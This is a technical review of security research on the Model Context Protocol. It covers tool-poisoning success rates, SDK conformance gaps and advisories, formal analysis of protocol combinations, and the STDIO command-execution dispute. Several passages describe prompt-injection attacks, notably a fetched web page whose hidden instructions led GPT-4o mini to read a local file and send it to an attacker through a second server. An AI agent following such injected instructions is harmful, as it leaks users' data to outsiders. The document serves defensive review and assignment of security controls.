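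In the remote-script test, Cursor and Cline ran the script "when explicitly instructed", according to the notes. If the user gave that instruction, the test did not measure tool poisoning. All seven products have probably changed since 2025, so the study is more useful for deciding what to check in a host than for choosing one.

### Separating the model from the software around it

Shaikh and Montaruli could better separate these effects because they ran the same models through every framework, except for one model that four frameworks couldn't support. Nine of the 12 configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. They also read the code and found that none of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for harmful content.

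The other three frameworks differed by accident. Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6% because it rejects two tools with the same name, which blocked attacks that imitated a legitimate tool. The smolagents framework, which presents tools to the model as program code, had a rate of 34.4%. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%. Models using it still produced harmful calls, but the component that carries out calls rarely completed them.

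Model choice therefore mattered more than framework choice on average, but framework choice had large effects in some cases. For Llama 4 Maverick, the success rate differed by up to 36.5 points among the nine similar configurations. An organisation that has chosen a model and a framework should test them together. The study doesn't contradict the results on the seven hosts, because a finished host adds permissions, warnings and an interface to a framework.

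A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent doesn't work. *Log-To-Leak* (2026), which tested attacks through tool metadata on four models and five servers, found that GPT-5 had trouble making compatible tool calls with two of the servers, so the attack never had a chance to take effect there. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how many tasks their agents could complete without an attack. A convincing test reports that figure alongside the attack success rate, as Maloyan and Namiot did for isolation.

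*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested two kinds of attack on WebMCP, a separate scheme through which web pages offer tools to agents. One kind targeted the way pages register tools, and the other relied on persuasive descriptions. The registration attacks worked every time on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 94% to 100% of the time on average on the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The success of the description attacks depended much more on the model. One fell from 35% to 17% between the generations, while another stayed at 36%. Using a better model can help against persuasive text, but it doesn't fix a flaw in how tools are registered.

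### What a protocol can fix

Several research groups have listed MCP's threats. *MCPSecBench* lists 17 types of attack, Shaikh and Montaruli list 25 classes, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) list 38 in *MCP-38*, and Huang and colleagues list 57. The totals differ mostly because some groups divided the subject more finely than others. Huang and colleagues also scored severity, giving tool poisoning 46.5 points out of 50, but they assigned the scores themselves and acknowledge that this was subjective.

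The lists are more useful for identifying who can fix a problem. Shen and colleagues included only threats that someone had demonstrated in a laboratory or in real use, and grouped them by remedy. For example, poisoned descriptions require checks on the text, while impersonated servers require cryptographic proof of identity. *MCP-DPT* assigns each threat to the part of the system that should stop it, and finds that existing defences cluster around tools, often because they are easiest to build there, while hosts, connections and server registries have less protection. *MCPSecBench* (2025) classifies threats and also provides malicious servers, a vulnerable client and attacks on the connection, so researchers can test existing defences.

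Gaire and colleagues also distinguish attacks from accidental errors. Even without an attacker, a model might make up an argument for a tool call and send a customer's address to a public log. Attack success rates don't include such failures, so a low rate doesn't show that a model is safe in general.

Taken together, the experiments suggest that a protocol can do most about origin, integrity and permission.

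| Problem | What a specification can require | What still depends on the host, model or user |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Proof of which server sent a message, and a label on its text | Whether the model gives labelled text less weight |
| Integrity | A signature or fingerprint that reveals changes to a definition | Whether the original text was harmful |
| Permission | Consent before a tool acts or data moves between servers | Whether the user reads the request, and what the agent does within its permissions |
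| Meaning | Rules for displaying and checking text | Whether anyone recognises a harmful instruction |

### Can a specification stop injection?

The argument that a protocol can't fix prompt injection rests on David C's point that models can't reliably separate instructions from data, and that rules about messages don't change this. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents in healthcare, likewise calls prompt injection a structural feature rather than a fixable bug. Shaikh and Montaruli cite *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, as a formal version of this view.

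A specification that banned instructions from tool descriptions would also exclude instructions that legitimate tools need. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looked for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine told the model to use a related tool instead, which is useful advice but has much the same grammatical form as an attack. Many of the attacks it missed were written in another language, read like company policy or were outside the description.

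They also suggest a field that marks text as either description or instruction, so that hosts can treat the two differently. This could help with honest servers, but a malicious server would mark its instructions as description, and the host would still have to stop the model from following them.

A specification can still limit the damage even if the model is fooled. With AG2, models produced harmful calls, but few had any effect. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a secure choice, because its protection is a side effect and a different configuration would carry out the calls. A specification could provide such protection deliberately, for instance by requiring hosts to get consent before data moves between servers. *Log-To-Leak* notes that lists of permitted tools, confirmation of each call and network restrictions change what an attacker can reach.

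This reply is convincing for attacks that need an unusual action, such as sending a password file to an unknown address, but weaker when the harmful action resembles the agent's normal work. Dziemian and colleagues chose such actions, including marking an email about an urgent contract deadline as read. An assistant that manages email needs permission to do that, and no data has to leave the server. Similarly, if the shop's assistant may issue refunds, a poisoned delivery note could contain instructions to issue one using valid arguments and the proper tool from a trusted server. A spending limit or a human check would restrict the loss, but the protocol cannot verify whether the customer is owed the money.

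## Checking whether software enforces the specification

A requirement protects users only if software enforces it. For example, Model Context Protocol (2026) requires servers that use HTTP to check the `Origin` header, in which a browser identifies the website that sent a request. The check prevents DNS rebinding, an attack in which a malicious web page gets the browser to treat a program on the user's machine as part of the attacker's site. If the header is present and invalid, the server must refuse the request.

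Maintainers have had to fix five of the ten official SDKs on this point. The Java SDK made no such check before version 1.0.0, "in violation of the MCP specification", according to GCVE's vulnerability record *GHSA-8jxr-pr72-r468* (2026). An attacker could therefore call any tool on a local server as if they were the user's own agent, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-35568 Detail* (2026). NVD's *CVE-2026-63118 Detail* (2026) records the same omission in the Ruby SDK before version 0.23.0. In the Python SDK, the protection was off by default until version 1.23.0, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025). OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) and *CVE-2026-34742* (2026) describe the same default in the TypeScript SDK before 1.24.0 and the Go SDK before 1.4.0. The Python and TypeScript advisories appeared in December 2025, nearly eight months before the one for Ruby.

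Most developers leave this work to an SDK, so their servers lack any checks the SDK omits. If the shop's developer had built a local order server with an early version of the Java SDK, a web page open in the worker's browser could have called `get_order` without going through the assistant, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection could not have prevented it. After the maintainers fix an SDK, each server stays exposed until its developer installs the new version.

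*AgentRFC* (2026), a framework for testing agent protocols, separates breaches of a specification's MUST clauses from hardening gaps, where software could be safer but the specification doesn't require it. The distinction determines who has to act, because the Java maintainers could fix their breach alone, while a hardening gap may need a change to the specification. Some breaches are harder to fix because the rule is vague. For example, *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) reports that injected text passed through an MCP SDK unchanged, although servers must sanitise tool outputs.

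### How many clauses are binding

Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, counted 275 normative clauses in the June 2025 revision of MCP. Of these, 59 (21.5%) are unconditional MUST clauses, 78 (28.4%) are conditional MUST clauses, and 138 (50.2%) use weaker words such as SHOULD and MAY. They treat the last two groups as optional, and argue that MCP's designers left so much optional because agents differ so widely. For example, a server whose tools never change does not need a rule about announcing changes.

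Calling the conditional clauses "optional" is misleading, because a developer can avoid a rule about HTTP only by not using HTTP. The `Origin` rule has this form, so it would count as optional under the paper's method, even though breaking it led to several high-severity advisories. A reviewer needs to know which of the 137 MUST clauses apply to the product under review.

### Omissions in ten SDKs

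Yang and colleagues then checked each of the ten official SDKs against all 275 clauses. They converted the code into a common list of functions and the conditions under which the SDK calls them. For each clause, a language model searched the list, read the relevant code and judged whether the SDK implemented the clause. If its confidence was low, the model searched again with new keywords and, as a last resort, searched the entire codebase. The 2,750 checks cost $541.87 in total.

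This process flagged 1,270 omissions. To measure its accuracy, three experts reviewed 20 flagged and 20 unflagged clauses for each SDK.

| SDK | Unconditional MUST clauses omitted, of 59 | Other clauses omitted, of 216 | Flagged clauses the experts confirmed, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 17 | 76 | 13 |
| TypeScript | 20 | 62 | 15 |
| Go | 18 | 62 | 18 |
| C# | 22 | 76 | 17 |
| Java | 24 | 82 | 18 |
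| Rust | 26 | 90 | 18 |
| Ruby | 35 | 132 | 18 |
| Swift | 35 | 135 | 20 |
| Kotlin | 36 | 111 | 18 |
| PHP | 42 | 169 | 17 |

The experts confirmed 172 of the 200 flagged clauses (86%), but only 65% of those for Python. They also found 27 omissions among the 200 clauses that the tool had passed. If these rates hold throughout each SDK, the false alarms and missed omissions roughly cancel out, and the true total is still close to 1,300.

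The SDKs omitted 275 of 590 unconditional clauses (47%) and 995 of 2,160 optional ones (46%). These similar rates don't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that developers tend to follow the mandatory core and skip the optional parts. Most omissions concern optional clauses only because the specification contains so many more of them. The paper gives the total for omitted optional clauses as 1,015, but its rows add up to 995, and only 995 fits the overall total of 1,270. Its PHP figures are also inconsistent by nine clauses, too few to affect the comparison.

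Omission rates differ much more between SDKs than between MUST and SHOULD clauses. Python omitted 29% of the unconditional clauses and PHP omitted 71%. So turning the most important SHOULD clauses into MUSTs, as Yang and colleagues recommend, would probably achieve little by itself. It could help through the conformance tests, because an SDK fails them only by breaking a MUST.

An omission is also not always the SDK's fault. The count covers the whole specification, which presumably includes rules for the host, such as displaying a confirmation prompt. An SDK has no user interface, so the host's developer has to implement those rules. Someone reviewing a finished product can therefore use the list of what its SDK omits as a list of what the product's own code must do.

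### How many omissions are exploitable

A language model then separated security risks from ordinary bugs by checking whether each missing rule would have limited what one side can send or when it can send it. An omission counted as exploitable if it gave an attacker control of either. The model classified 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions (99.6%) as exploitable.

The filter removed only five of 1,270 cases, so it did little to narrow them down. Nearly every rule in a message protocol limits the content or timing of some message, so nearly every omission meets the test by definition. One of the paper's examples is a recommendation that developers be able to configure how often one side pings the other to check that it is still responding. The maintainers labelled that report P3, which Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* defines as "Nice to haves, rare edge cases". The experts reviewed only the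 first step, so the study doesn't estimate how many of the remaining 1,265 cases an attacker could use.

The reports that Yang and colleagues sent to maintainers are better evidence, though there were only 26. Recipients confirmed 20 of them, including all three sent to the project's private security channel. Of 20 reports on the Python SDK, the maintainers labelled 15 "ready for work" and gave five of those high priority (three P0, two P1). They closed the other five as duplicates of the project's plan for conformance tests and invited the researchers to contribute their tool to that work. The Go and TypeScript maintainers confirmed one report each.

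Model Context Protocol defines "ready for work" as having enough information to start, and P0 as a failure of core functionality or a high-severity security flaw. The researchers left attack methods out of the public reports, so for most of the reports the label confirms that a feature is missing but not that an attack works. The acceptance rate also can't be applied to the other omissions, because the sample of 26, which the paper calls random, included 20 that concerned Python, which had only 7% of the flagged omissions.

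### A notice that a malicious server can withhold

The paper's leading example is the notice a server sends when its tools change. The specification recommends but does not require this notice. The TypeScript SDK sent it automatically. The Python SDK had a function for sending it but didn't call that function when a developer added or changed a tool. Yang and colleagues argue that a malicious server could therefore rewrite a tool description without the client noticing.

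An SDK could automatically notify clients when a server's tool definitions change, but this would not stop a malicious server from changing them silently. Its operator can delete the call that sends the notice or write the server without an SDK. A client that hasn't subscribed to these notices also gets none, even from a server that is not malicious. Automatic notices still help honest developers, whose users would otherwise keep working with outdated definitions. mcpkit's copy of the official test list now includes a check that servers send them.

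The client has to provide the safeguard against a malicious server. It receives tool definitions with the tool list and results from tool calls, although the paper says the changed description arrives when the client calls the tool. A client that compares each new list with the approved text can withhold a changed definition from the model until the user agrees, even if the server doesn't announce the change.

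Reviewers can assess other omissions the same way, by checking who runs the missing code and whom it protects. The `Origin` check runs on the server and protects the server's owner, so adding it to an SDK helps every honest developer who upgrades. The code that sends the change notice also runs on the server, but it protects the client's user, and a malicious server operator has no reason to keep it.

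### Confirming omissions by running the SDK

*MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined only the Python and TypeScript SDKs but required stronger evidence. It tested version 1.26.0 of the Python SDK and version 1.29.0 of the TypeScript SDK against the November 2025 revision, finishing in July 2026. Both versions already had the `Origin` protection switched on.

The tool MCPGuard handles the specification's two forms separately. The first is the schema, which might specify that a field is required, that a number must lie within a range, or that text must be a valid web address. Each SDK has its own version of the schema, which MCPGuard compares with the official one field by field, without using a language model. When the SDK's version lacks a limit, the tool creates a value that breaks the limit and passes it to the real SDK. If the SDK accepts the value, this confirms the gap.

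The second form is prose, from which MCPGuard extracted 485 behavioural rules. Yang and colleagues had counted 275 clauses in the previous revision, and *AgentRFC* extracted only 37 from eight specification documents. Any percentage of "binding" clauses therefore depends heavily on how researchers divide the text. For each rule, MCPGuard collects up to 4,000 characters of relevant code and asks GPT-5.5 three times whether a required check is missing. If most of the answers are yes, the tool examines the complete code and, where it can, runs the forbidden sequence of messages. It found no relevant code for about 30% of the rules, which it skipped and did not count as followed.

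The study confirmed 13 gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK, and the SDKs' developers reproduced them. Seven gaps occur in both, so there are 25 distinct ones.

| Type of gap | Python | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| A required field can be missing | 1 | 2 |
| A number can fall outside its range | 3 | 0 |
| A web address or similar identifier can be malformed | 3 | 12 |
| A template for such identifiers can be malformed | 2 | 2 |
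| Encoded data can be malformed | 2 | 0 |
| A mandatory check before an action is missing | 1 | 1 |
| The SDK doesn't fully enforce declared capabilities | 1 | 1 |
| A mandatory authorization rule is missing | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 19 |

Most of these gaps are modest. In 21 of the 27 schema gaps, the SDK accepts text in the wrong format, which does harm only if later code displays, stores or opens it unsafely. The five gaps in prose rules are probably more important because they concern permissions and the order of actions. Sun and colleagues are withholding the details until the developers have fixed the gaps. None of the schema checks would stop tool poisoning.

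When the code was run, 27 of 44 suspected schema gaps survived, but only 5 of 39 suspected gaps in prose rules did. In one rejected case, the code that GPT-5.5 read did not check that the connection had been initialised, but an outer layer of the SDK refused the request.

This is a reason for caution about the 1,270 omissions in the earlier study, which also relied on a language model reading selected code. The 13% survival rate can't be applied to them directly because Yang and colleagues counted missing recommendations as omissions, while Sun and colleagues concentrated on mandatory rules, and the two studies used different versions of the specification. But any gap a language model reports is only a lead until someone has reproduced it.

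The findings concern version 1 of these two SDKs. SDKs adopt new revisions on their own schedules, according to Model Context Protocol, and these two received the July 2026 revision in version 2, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. The redesign may have closed some of the gaps and introduced others.

### From the SDK to public servers

Sun and colleagues also tested whether these gaps appear in deployed software. They sent malformed values to 32 public servers written in TypeScript, including some from Google, Microsoft and Adobe, using one harmless request per test. All 32 accepted two kinds of malformed web address in the information that client and server exchange when they connect.

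A third test put a malformed identifier in a request to read data, and the servers responded differently. Eleven didn't offer the feature. Of the other 21, 15 rejected the identifier, five searched for it and found nothing, and one accepted it. Developers had apparently written their own checks, or got them from elsewhere, for a value their software had to act on.

The results fit the claim that omissions spread from SDKs, but they don't prove it. As the paper points out elsewhere, probing a deployed server can't show whether a fault comes from the SDK or the server's own code, and its own test has the same limitation. Software can also accept a malformed address without being harmed by it. The third test suggests that a reviewer should examine both which SDK received a value and what the product does with it.

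### What a passed conformance suite establishes

The two SDK versions that Sun and colleagues tested each passed all 42 applicable checks in the official conformance suite. A second suite, from the company Yaw Labs, graded them 96 and 94 and found no failures in required checks. Neither suite exposed any of the 32 gaps.

As their developers intended, the suites connect to a running server, send mostly valid messages and check the replies. This is a good way to find out whether a client and server from different developers will work together. But to find out whether a server enforces a limit, a test has to send a value that breaks it, and if the test's client uses an SDK that rejects the value, the value never reaches the server. Sun and colleagues avoided this by sending some messages with a client that didn't use an SDK, and recommend using both kinds of test.

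The project's SDK tiers depend partly on these scores. Harper and Weinberger (2025) proposed the tiers to set expectations for features, maintenance and quality. The top tier requires a score of 100%, but Model Context Protocol doesn't count pending, skipped or disputed tests, or tests for experimental features. No tier requires an SDK to support extensions. Under SEP-2484 (Model Context Protocol, *Conformance tests required for final SEPs*), assessors use a fixed release of the test suite, so a new test doesn't affect any SDK's tier until they adopt a later release.

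A perfect conformance score can leave out failed assertions. In *Conformance evidence*, one project's test record for the July 2026 requirements, the project passed all 37 scored scenarios and the test command reported success, but 30 assertions failed. All 30 were in unscored scenarios for the Tasks extension, which the project had switched off, so the failures did not affect its users. But a product with Tasks switched on could get the same score with the same failures.

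Servers and clients also get separate scores. In an August 2026 audit, the official PHP SDK passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*. Nearly all the client failures concerned OAuth. The PHP developers had listed these failures openly, but someone who saw only the server score would not have known that an agent built on the same SDK might handle authorization incorrectly.

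Many security rules have no test. For 12 SEPs, mcpkit lists 79 requirements with a test and 78 that the official suite excludes. Eighteen of the exclusions are harmless, because the July redesign made the rule unnecessary or the rule now belongs to Tasks. Others matter more, including two rules about the object that records where a paused call stopped. When a client returns this object, the server MUST treat it as potentially hostile, and it MUST protect the object against changes. The suite excludes both rules because testers can't observe them in messages, though it checks that a server rejects an altered object. A server that passes has caught the alteration in the test, but a weak protection scheme might still miss a more sophisticated one. The suite also excludes a rule that servers must control access to their tools and data.

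The test results also apply only to the software tested. Sun and colleagues ran both suites against the SDKs' reference servers, but the shop's server could use the same SDK with different settings, an older version or extra code of its own. Any developer can run the official suite on a finished product, so a reviewer can ask the shop for its own results, along with the suite's version, the protocol revision and the tests that didn't count towards the score.

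## Controls that no specification assigns to anyone

Conformance tests cover one client or server at a time, but an agent often uses several servers together. *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025), an article from the software security company Snyk, describes a leak that required two servers. The researcher connected LibreChat, an open-source chat application running GPT-4o mini, to one server that fetched web pages and another that converted web pages or local files to plain text.

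The user asked the agent to fetch a page, which contained hidden instructions from an attacker. The model followed them by reading a local file through the second server and sending its contents to the attacker through the first. Every message was valid, and LibreChat never asked the user for approval.

### Who could have prevented the leak

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, from June 2026, uses this case as its main example and treats both servers as working correctly, which isn't quite true, because the second server would open any file its process could read and fetch any web address, including internal ones. Snyk reported both flaws in May 2025 and supplied fixes the next day, and the project merged them.

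A repaired server can still be used in the same kind of leak. If it is allowed to read only a company's documents folder, an attacker can no longer get the machine's system files but can still get the documents.

| Party | Possible control | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the web server | Filter the page | No filter recognises every harmful instruction |
| Developer of the file server | Restrict which folders it reads | The server can't tell whether the user or a web page prompted a request |
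| Developer of the model | Train it to ignore such instructions | Training makes attacks less likely to work but gives no guarantee |
| Developer of the host | Restrict file access and outgoing messages once outside text has arrived | MCP doesn't require this |
| Person who connected the servers | Keep them in separate agents | This person has to realise that the combination is dangerous |
| User | Refuse the calls | LibreChat didn't ask |

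The best place for this control is the host, because only the host handles the page, the file request and the outgoing message. A confirmation prompt for each call may not be enough. In another of Snyk's tests, the code editor Cursor displayed an approval prompt for a command that began as expected but ended with a harmful addition. The researcher thought most people would approve it.

A more useful rule would cover the whole sequence. Snyk's *Securing the MCP Servers Ecosystem* recommends blocking flows from untrusted content to sensitive data and then to a public destination. Snyk promotes its own tools for this, but the rule fits the case. It would also block some legitimate work, as strict isolation did in Maloyan and Namiot's experiments.

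The MCP project may eventually have a place for such a rule. The charter of its Security Interest Group names interceptors, which inspect messages between clients and servers, as the main place to enforce security decisions while an agent is running. An interceptor would have to cover all of a host's connections, because one that watched a single connection would see only part of the leak.

### How AgentThread finds missing rules

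*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* uses a framework called AgentThread to search for such gaps systematically. The paper applies it to MCP, A2A and three other protocols: the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which has built-in identity checks and encryption; the Agent Communication Protocol, which is now archived; and the Agent Client Protocol, which gives access to coding agents.

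The process has four steps:

1. The researchers collect each protocol's specification, schemas, examples and SDKs. Software helps them extract the clauses that affect security and record whom each clause binds and how strongly.
2. A compiler turns these records into a model in TLA+, a language that describes a system as states and the steps between them.
3. A program called TLC explores sequences of up to 12 operations, looking for one that breaks a security rule.
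4. Where possible, the researchers run that sequence against a real SDK or server. Otherwise they look in the code for the missing control.

In the two-server case, fetching the page puts outside text in the model's context. No clause forbids the host from reading a file afterwards, so the formal model allows that step and the later step that sends the file out. According to AgentThread's record for this control, the specification doesn't mention it, the SDK doesn't enforce it, and no protocol is responsible for it.

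The formal model can show that the rules permit a leak, but not how often a real agent would follow the attacker's instructions, because it doesn't simulate how a language model makes decisions.

### What a failed check means

Like AgentRFC, AgentThread separates breaches of a specification from missing hardening. It also has labels for missed recommendations and unassigned duties.

| Label | Example | Who has to act |
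|---|---|---|
| Breach of a MUST | MCP servers must sanitise tool outputs, but five injected texts passed through the SDK unchanged | The developer of the software |
| Missed recommendation | An MCP session ends, but its credential still works. The specification only recommends limits on a token's lifetime | The developer, or the maintainers if they decide to require more |
| Missing hardening | An A2A agent passes on more authority than it received, and no clause limits this | The protocol's maintainers |
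| Unassigned duty | Text from one MCP server leads to a file leak through another | Nobody, until someone accepts the duty |

The example is less clearly a breach than its label suggests, because the sanitising rule applies to servers, and an SDK mostly passes on whatever the server's developer gives it. The researchers' tests on three official MCP servers are more direct evidence. All 11 injection patterns passed through unsanitised, five of them through the web-fetching server.

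But Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* describes these servers as educational examples that are not ready for production, and says the project doesn't accept vulnerability reports for their repository. Anyone who deploys one anyway, as Snyk's researcher did with the web-fetching server, has to do the security work that its authors have declined.

The session example is out of date because AgentThread tested the November 2025 revision, and the July 2026 revision removed sessions. A credential can still remain valid after the work it was issued for has ended, so someone has to decide when to revoke it.

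### Thirty-five findings and thirty more in combination

The researchers applied 11 checks to the five protocols, which gave 55 results: 35 findings, 10 passes and 10 cases where the check didn't apply or the researchers didn't run it. MCP failed all ten checks that applied to it. ANP did best, with five failures. The paper names two gaps that all five protocols share, in audit records and in the handling of credentials. Its table shows two more, in user consent and in safe defaults.

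According to that table, tests on real software confirmed 12 of the 35 findings, and the other 23 concern the specifications alone. A second table lists more confirmed failures for ANP and the Agent Client Protocol, which would bring the number confirmed to about 20. The paper doesn't explain the difference. TLC found only 24 violations in the five individual protocols, so some of the 35 findings presumably come from reading the specifications and code.

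Of the 80 implementation tests, 64 covered SDKs, nine covered combinations of protocols and seven covered the official MCP servers. A gap in a specification doesn't always leave software exposed. MCP's session rules failed a check in the formal model, but one test showed that the HTTP layer beneath them provided the missing protection in practice.

The additional 30 failures come from eight combinations, such as two MCP servers or an MCP server and a group of A2A agents. The researchers checked 43 security rules across these combinations and found sequences of steps that broke 30 of them. In one, a poisoned MCP result reaches an agent that coordinates others through A2A. The coordinator then gives another agent more authority than that agent should have, and neither protocol's audit record covers the whole exchange.

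The two combinations with ANP also failed, even though ANP agents can verify one another's identity. Verifying identity has the same limit here as in AttestMCP.

Only two of the eight combinations had any tests on real software, so most of the 30 failures have been shown only in a formal model. The researchers warn against using the figures to estimate how common such problems are. They chose the security rules themselves, and a protocol's designers may never have intended to meet all of them. A pass also doesn't rule out an attack that exceeds the 12-operation limit.

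A reviewer can still use the results as a list of places where nobody may be responsible. Approving the two servers separately wouldn't reveal any of the 30.

### The dispute over local servers

Sometimes the parties know about a risk but disagree about who should control it. In April 2026, OX Security published research on STDIO (standard input/output), the method MCP uses to connect to local servers. The host runs a command from its configuration to start the server on the same machine, and the two exchange messages through the server's input and output.

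The SDK runs whatever command it receives. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the SDK returns an error only after running it. This is harmless when a trusted developer wrote the command. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes products in which an outsider could supply the command through a web interface or by getting a coding agent to edit its own configuration.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that researchers ran commands on six live services and that nine of 11 MCP registries accepted a malicious test package. The figure of 200,000 servers in the title is less reliable. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the researchers extrapolated it from 7,000 servers they found on public addresses with STDIO active. A server with STDIO active isn't necessarily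 open to this attack, because the attacker also needs a way to change the command.

OX Security asked Anthropic to change the protocol's design, but Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". VentureBeat notes that this was Anthropic's only on-the-record comment. OX is the source for the fuller position attributed to Anthropic, that STDIO is a secure default and developers must sanitise input.

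The best argument for leaving STDIO unchanged is that its purpose is to start local programs. Under this trust model, anyone who can edit the configuration has permission to run commands on the machine. An SDK restriction would either stop legitimate servers from starting or move the problem into the programs it still allowed.

The MCP project's current security policy, in a copy of the Model Context Protocol documentation, similarly states, "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox." The SDK doesn't protect the host and a local server from each other, because a malicious server can already run any code once the host has started it. An organisation that runs local servers with reduced permissions has to enforce those limits itself.

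OX's best argument is that so many independent teams made the same mistake. A change to the official SDKs could protect all their products, whereas guidance depends on every developer reading and following it. OX suggested either letting users choose only from commands the developer had set in advance, or making developers switch on a setting with "unsafe" in its name before the SDK would run arbitrary commands.

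One of OX's own findings weakens the case for a short list of permitted programs in the SDK. The developers of Flowise, a tool for building agents, already allowed only certain commands, but OX used a permitted command to run a forbidden one. The SDK's list could fail in the same way, because many local servers need general-purpose programs that can run almost anything. A list of complete commands, with their arguments fixed, would be safer but less flexible.

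The "unsafe" setting avoids this problem. It would not stop any attack by itself, and some developers would copy it unthinkingly from sample code. But it would make a dangerous choice visible to anyone reading the code, and STDIO would work as before. Anthropic's trust model is sound when only an administrator can edit the configuration. If a product lets strangers or the agent edit it, the product's developer has broken that assumption and is responsible for fixing the problem, but the SDK could have made the mistake harder to overlook.

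In guidance published a month later, the NSA says that secure defaults have to come from careful implementation, clearer specifications, and tools that check the result.

### What downstream projects did

At publication, OX listed ten affected products. Three had patches (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT), one had a warning, and the other six had only been reported. The list contains nine vulnerability numbers, not the ten OX counts, because two products share one.

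As of 1 May, VentureBeat listed the fix for the agent builder LangFlow as partial and listed no confirmed patch for the code editor Windsurf. Each patch fixed the weakness in one product and left STDIO unchanged, so a company could update LiteLLM and then create the same weakness in another product.

Nine days after OX first contacted it in January, Anthropic updated its security guidance to advise caution with STDIO. OX's researchers said this fixed nothing. Carter Rees, an AI executive, told VentureBeat that the update was "a meaningful step" but that guidance can't replace a control in the software.

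flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a commentary on a security blog, collects other responses.

| Project | Response | Who is left with the duty |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain, a library for building agents | Application authors must validate untrusted input | The application's developer |
| FastMCP, a library for building MCP software | Not a vulnerability, because the MCP specification calls for this behaviour | Nobody named, though the response points to the specification |
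| Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent | A known issue with no fix planned soon | Nobody named |
| Cursor | By design, because the user must accept the change | The user |

The blog's author treats these as the same answer, but they make different parties responsible. If a developer builds an application with LangChain and expects users to catch bad commands, everyone could assume that someone else is checking.

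Cursor's answer depends on what the user can see. VentureBeat objects that the approval screen in these coding tools doesn't show that accepting a configuration change may run a command. A user who doesn't know this can click "accept" without knowingly taking responsibility for the result.

### Recording an owner for every control

A reviewer can start from AgentThread's records. Each one lists the relevant clause and its strength, any related security policy, the party the specification names as responsible, what the SDK enforces, the type of gap and the evidence. The researchers wrote 35 of these records for four protocols and found 32 gaps. In 18 of them, the specification named a responsible party but the SDK had no way to enforce the control. Apart from basic checks on message format and sessions, ANP's identity check was the only security control with both an owner and enforcement.

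Since an SDK can't enforce everything, a reviewer also has to record what the host, the server's own code and the organisation's settings enforce.

Published threat lists can help fill in the rows. CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, covers the software supply chain, identity and access, and deployment. For hosts, *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) examines six safeguards in the same seven products that Huang and colleagues compared: checks on tool definitions, visible arguments, injection detection, warnings, sandboxing and audit logs. Each safeguard needs its own row because a vendor may provide one and not another.

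HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* covers a server for Vault, the company's product for storing passwords and keys. It discusses tool poisoning and changes to tools after approval, but excludes weaknesses in the underlying AI model. That exclusion is reasonable for a server's developer, but the organisation that uses the server still has to assign responsibility for that risk to someone else, such as the person who chooses the model.

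Suppose the online shop gives its assistant two more servers, a local one that reads company documents and a remote one that sends email. Part of its record might look like this:

| Control | What MCP provides | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitise order data | A MUST for servers | Developer of the order server | Results of a test with harmless marked text |
| Ask before sending email | A SHOULD for the host | IT administrator, who controls the host's settings | A locked setting and a test call that triggers the prompt |
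| Choose the command that starts the document server | The SDK runs any command | IT administrator | A configuration file that the worker and the agent can't edit |
| Limit what the document server can reach | The security policy leaves isolation to the deployment | IT administrator | The sandbox settings and a failed attempt to read a forbidden file |
| Check large refunds | No rule about whether a refund is justified | Support manager | A screen that displays the order, the amount and the reason |
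| Keep outside text from causing a document leak | No rule across servers | Nobody yet | None |

The owner of a control has to be able to see the problem and stop it. The support manager can judge a refund if the screen displays the relevant facts, but not a command that starts a local server. "The user" is therefore a poor choice of owner for most technical controls. Naming only a company is also too vague, because the shop needs to know whom to contact when a setting changes or a test fails.

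The last row is again the two-server problem, in which a customer's delivery note could lead the assistant to read a company document and email it to an outsider. The shop could assign this control to the host's vendor if the vendor agrees to enforce a rule across servers. If not, the IT administrator could put the document and email servers in separate assistants. A manager could also accept the risk, but the record should then include that manager's name and reasons.

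Such a gap is harder to report to the MCP project than a bug. Under the project's policy, reports go to the affected repository, and an SDK's maintainers check whether other official SDKs share the fault. A leak between two unrelated servers has no obvious repository. The Model Context Protocol documentation refers disclosure questions that don't fit one repository to the Security Interest Group, whose advice isn't binding. The group's charter excludes hardening guides for individual products, so the shop would still need instructions from its host's vendor.

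Ownership can also change with a protocol update. Kale argues that the July 2026 revision moved security work from the protocol to the people who build and run the software. For example, the shop's record now needs a row for checking who may use the identifiers that replaced sessions. The order server's developer is the likely owner of that check.

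## How to review a capability before it enters a specification

The online shop's record assigns controls for software that people already use. Adding or moving a control is much easier while the capability is still a proposal. The *Self-Review Questionnaire* (2025) from W3C, the web's main standards body, advises designers of web features to answer its security and privacy questions early, because fixing a problem after release may force browsers to make breaking changes.

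Suppose a developer at the shop proposes an MCP extension called standing approvals. The assistant currently asks the worker to confirm every refund. With the extension, a single approval from the worker would let the assistant issue refunds of up to £20 for the next 30 days without asking again. The host would attach the approval's terms to each call so that the server could check them.

### Describe the change in authority

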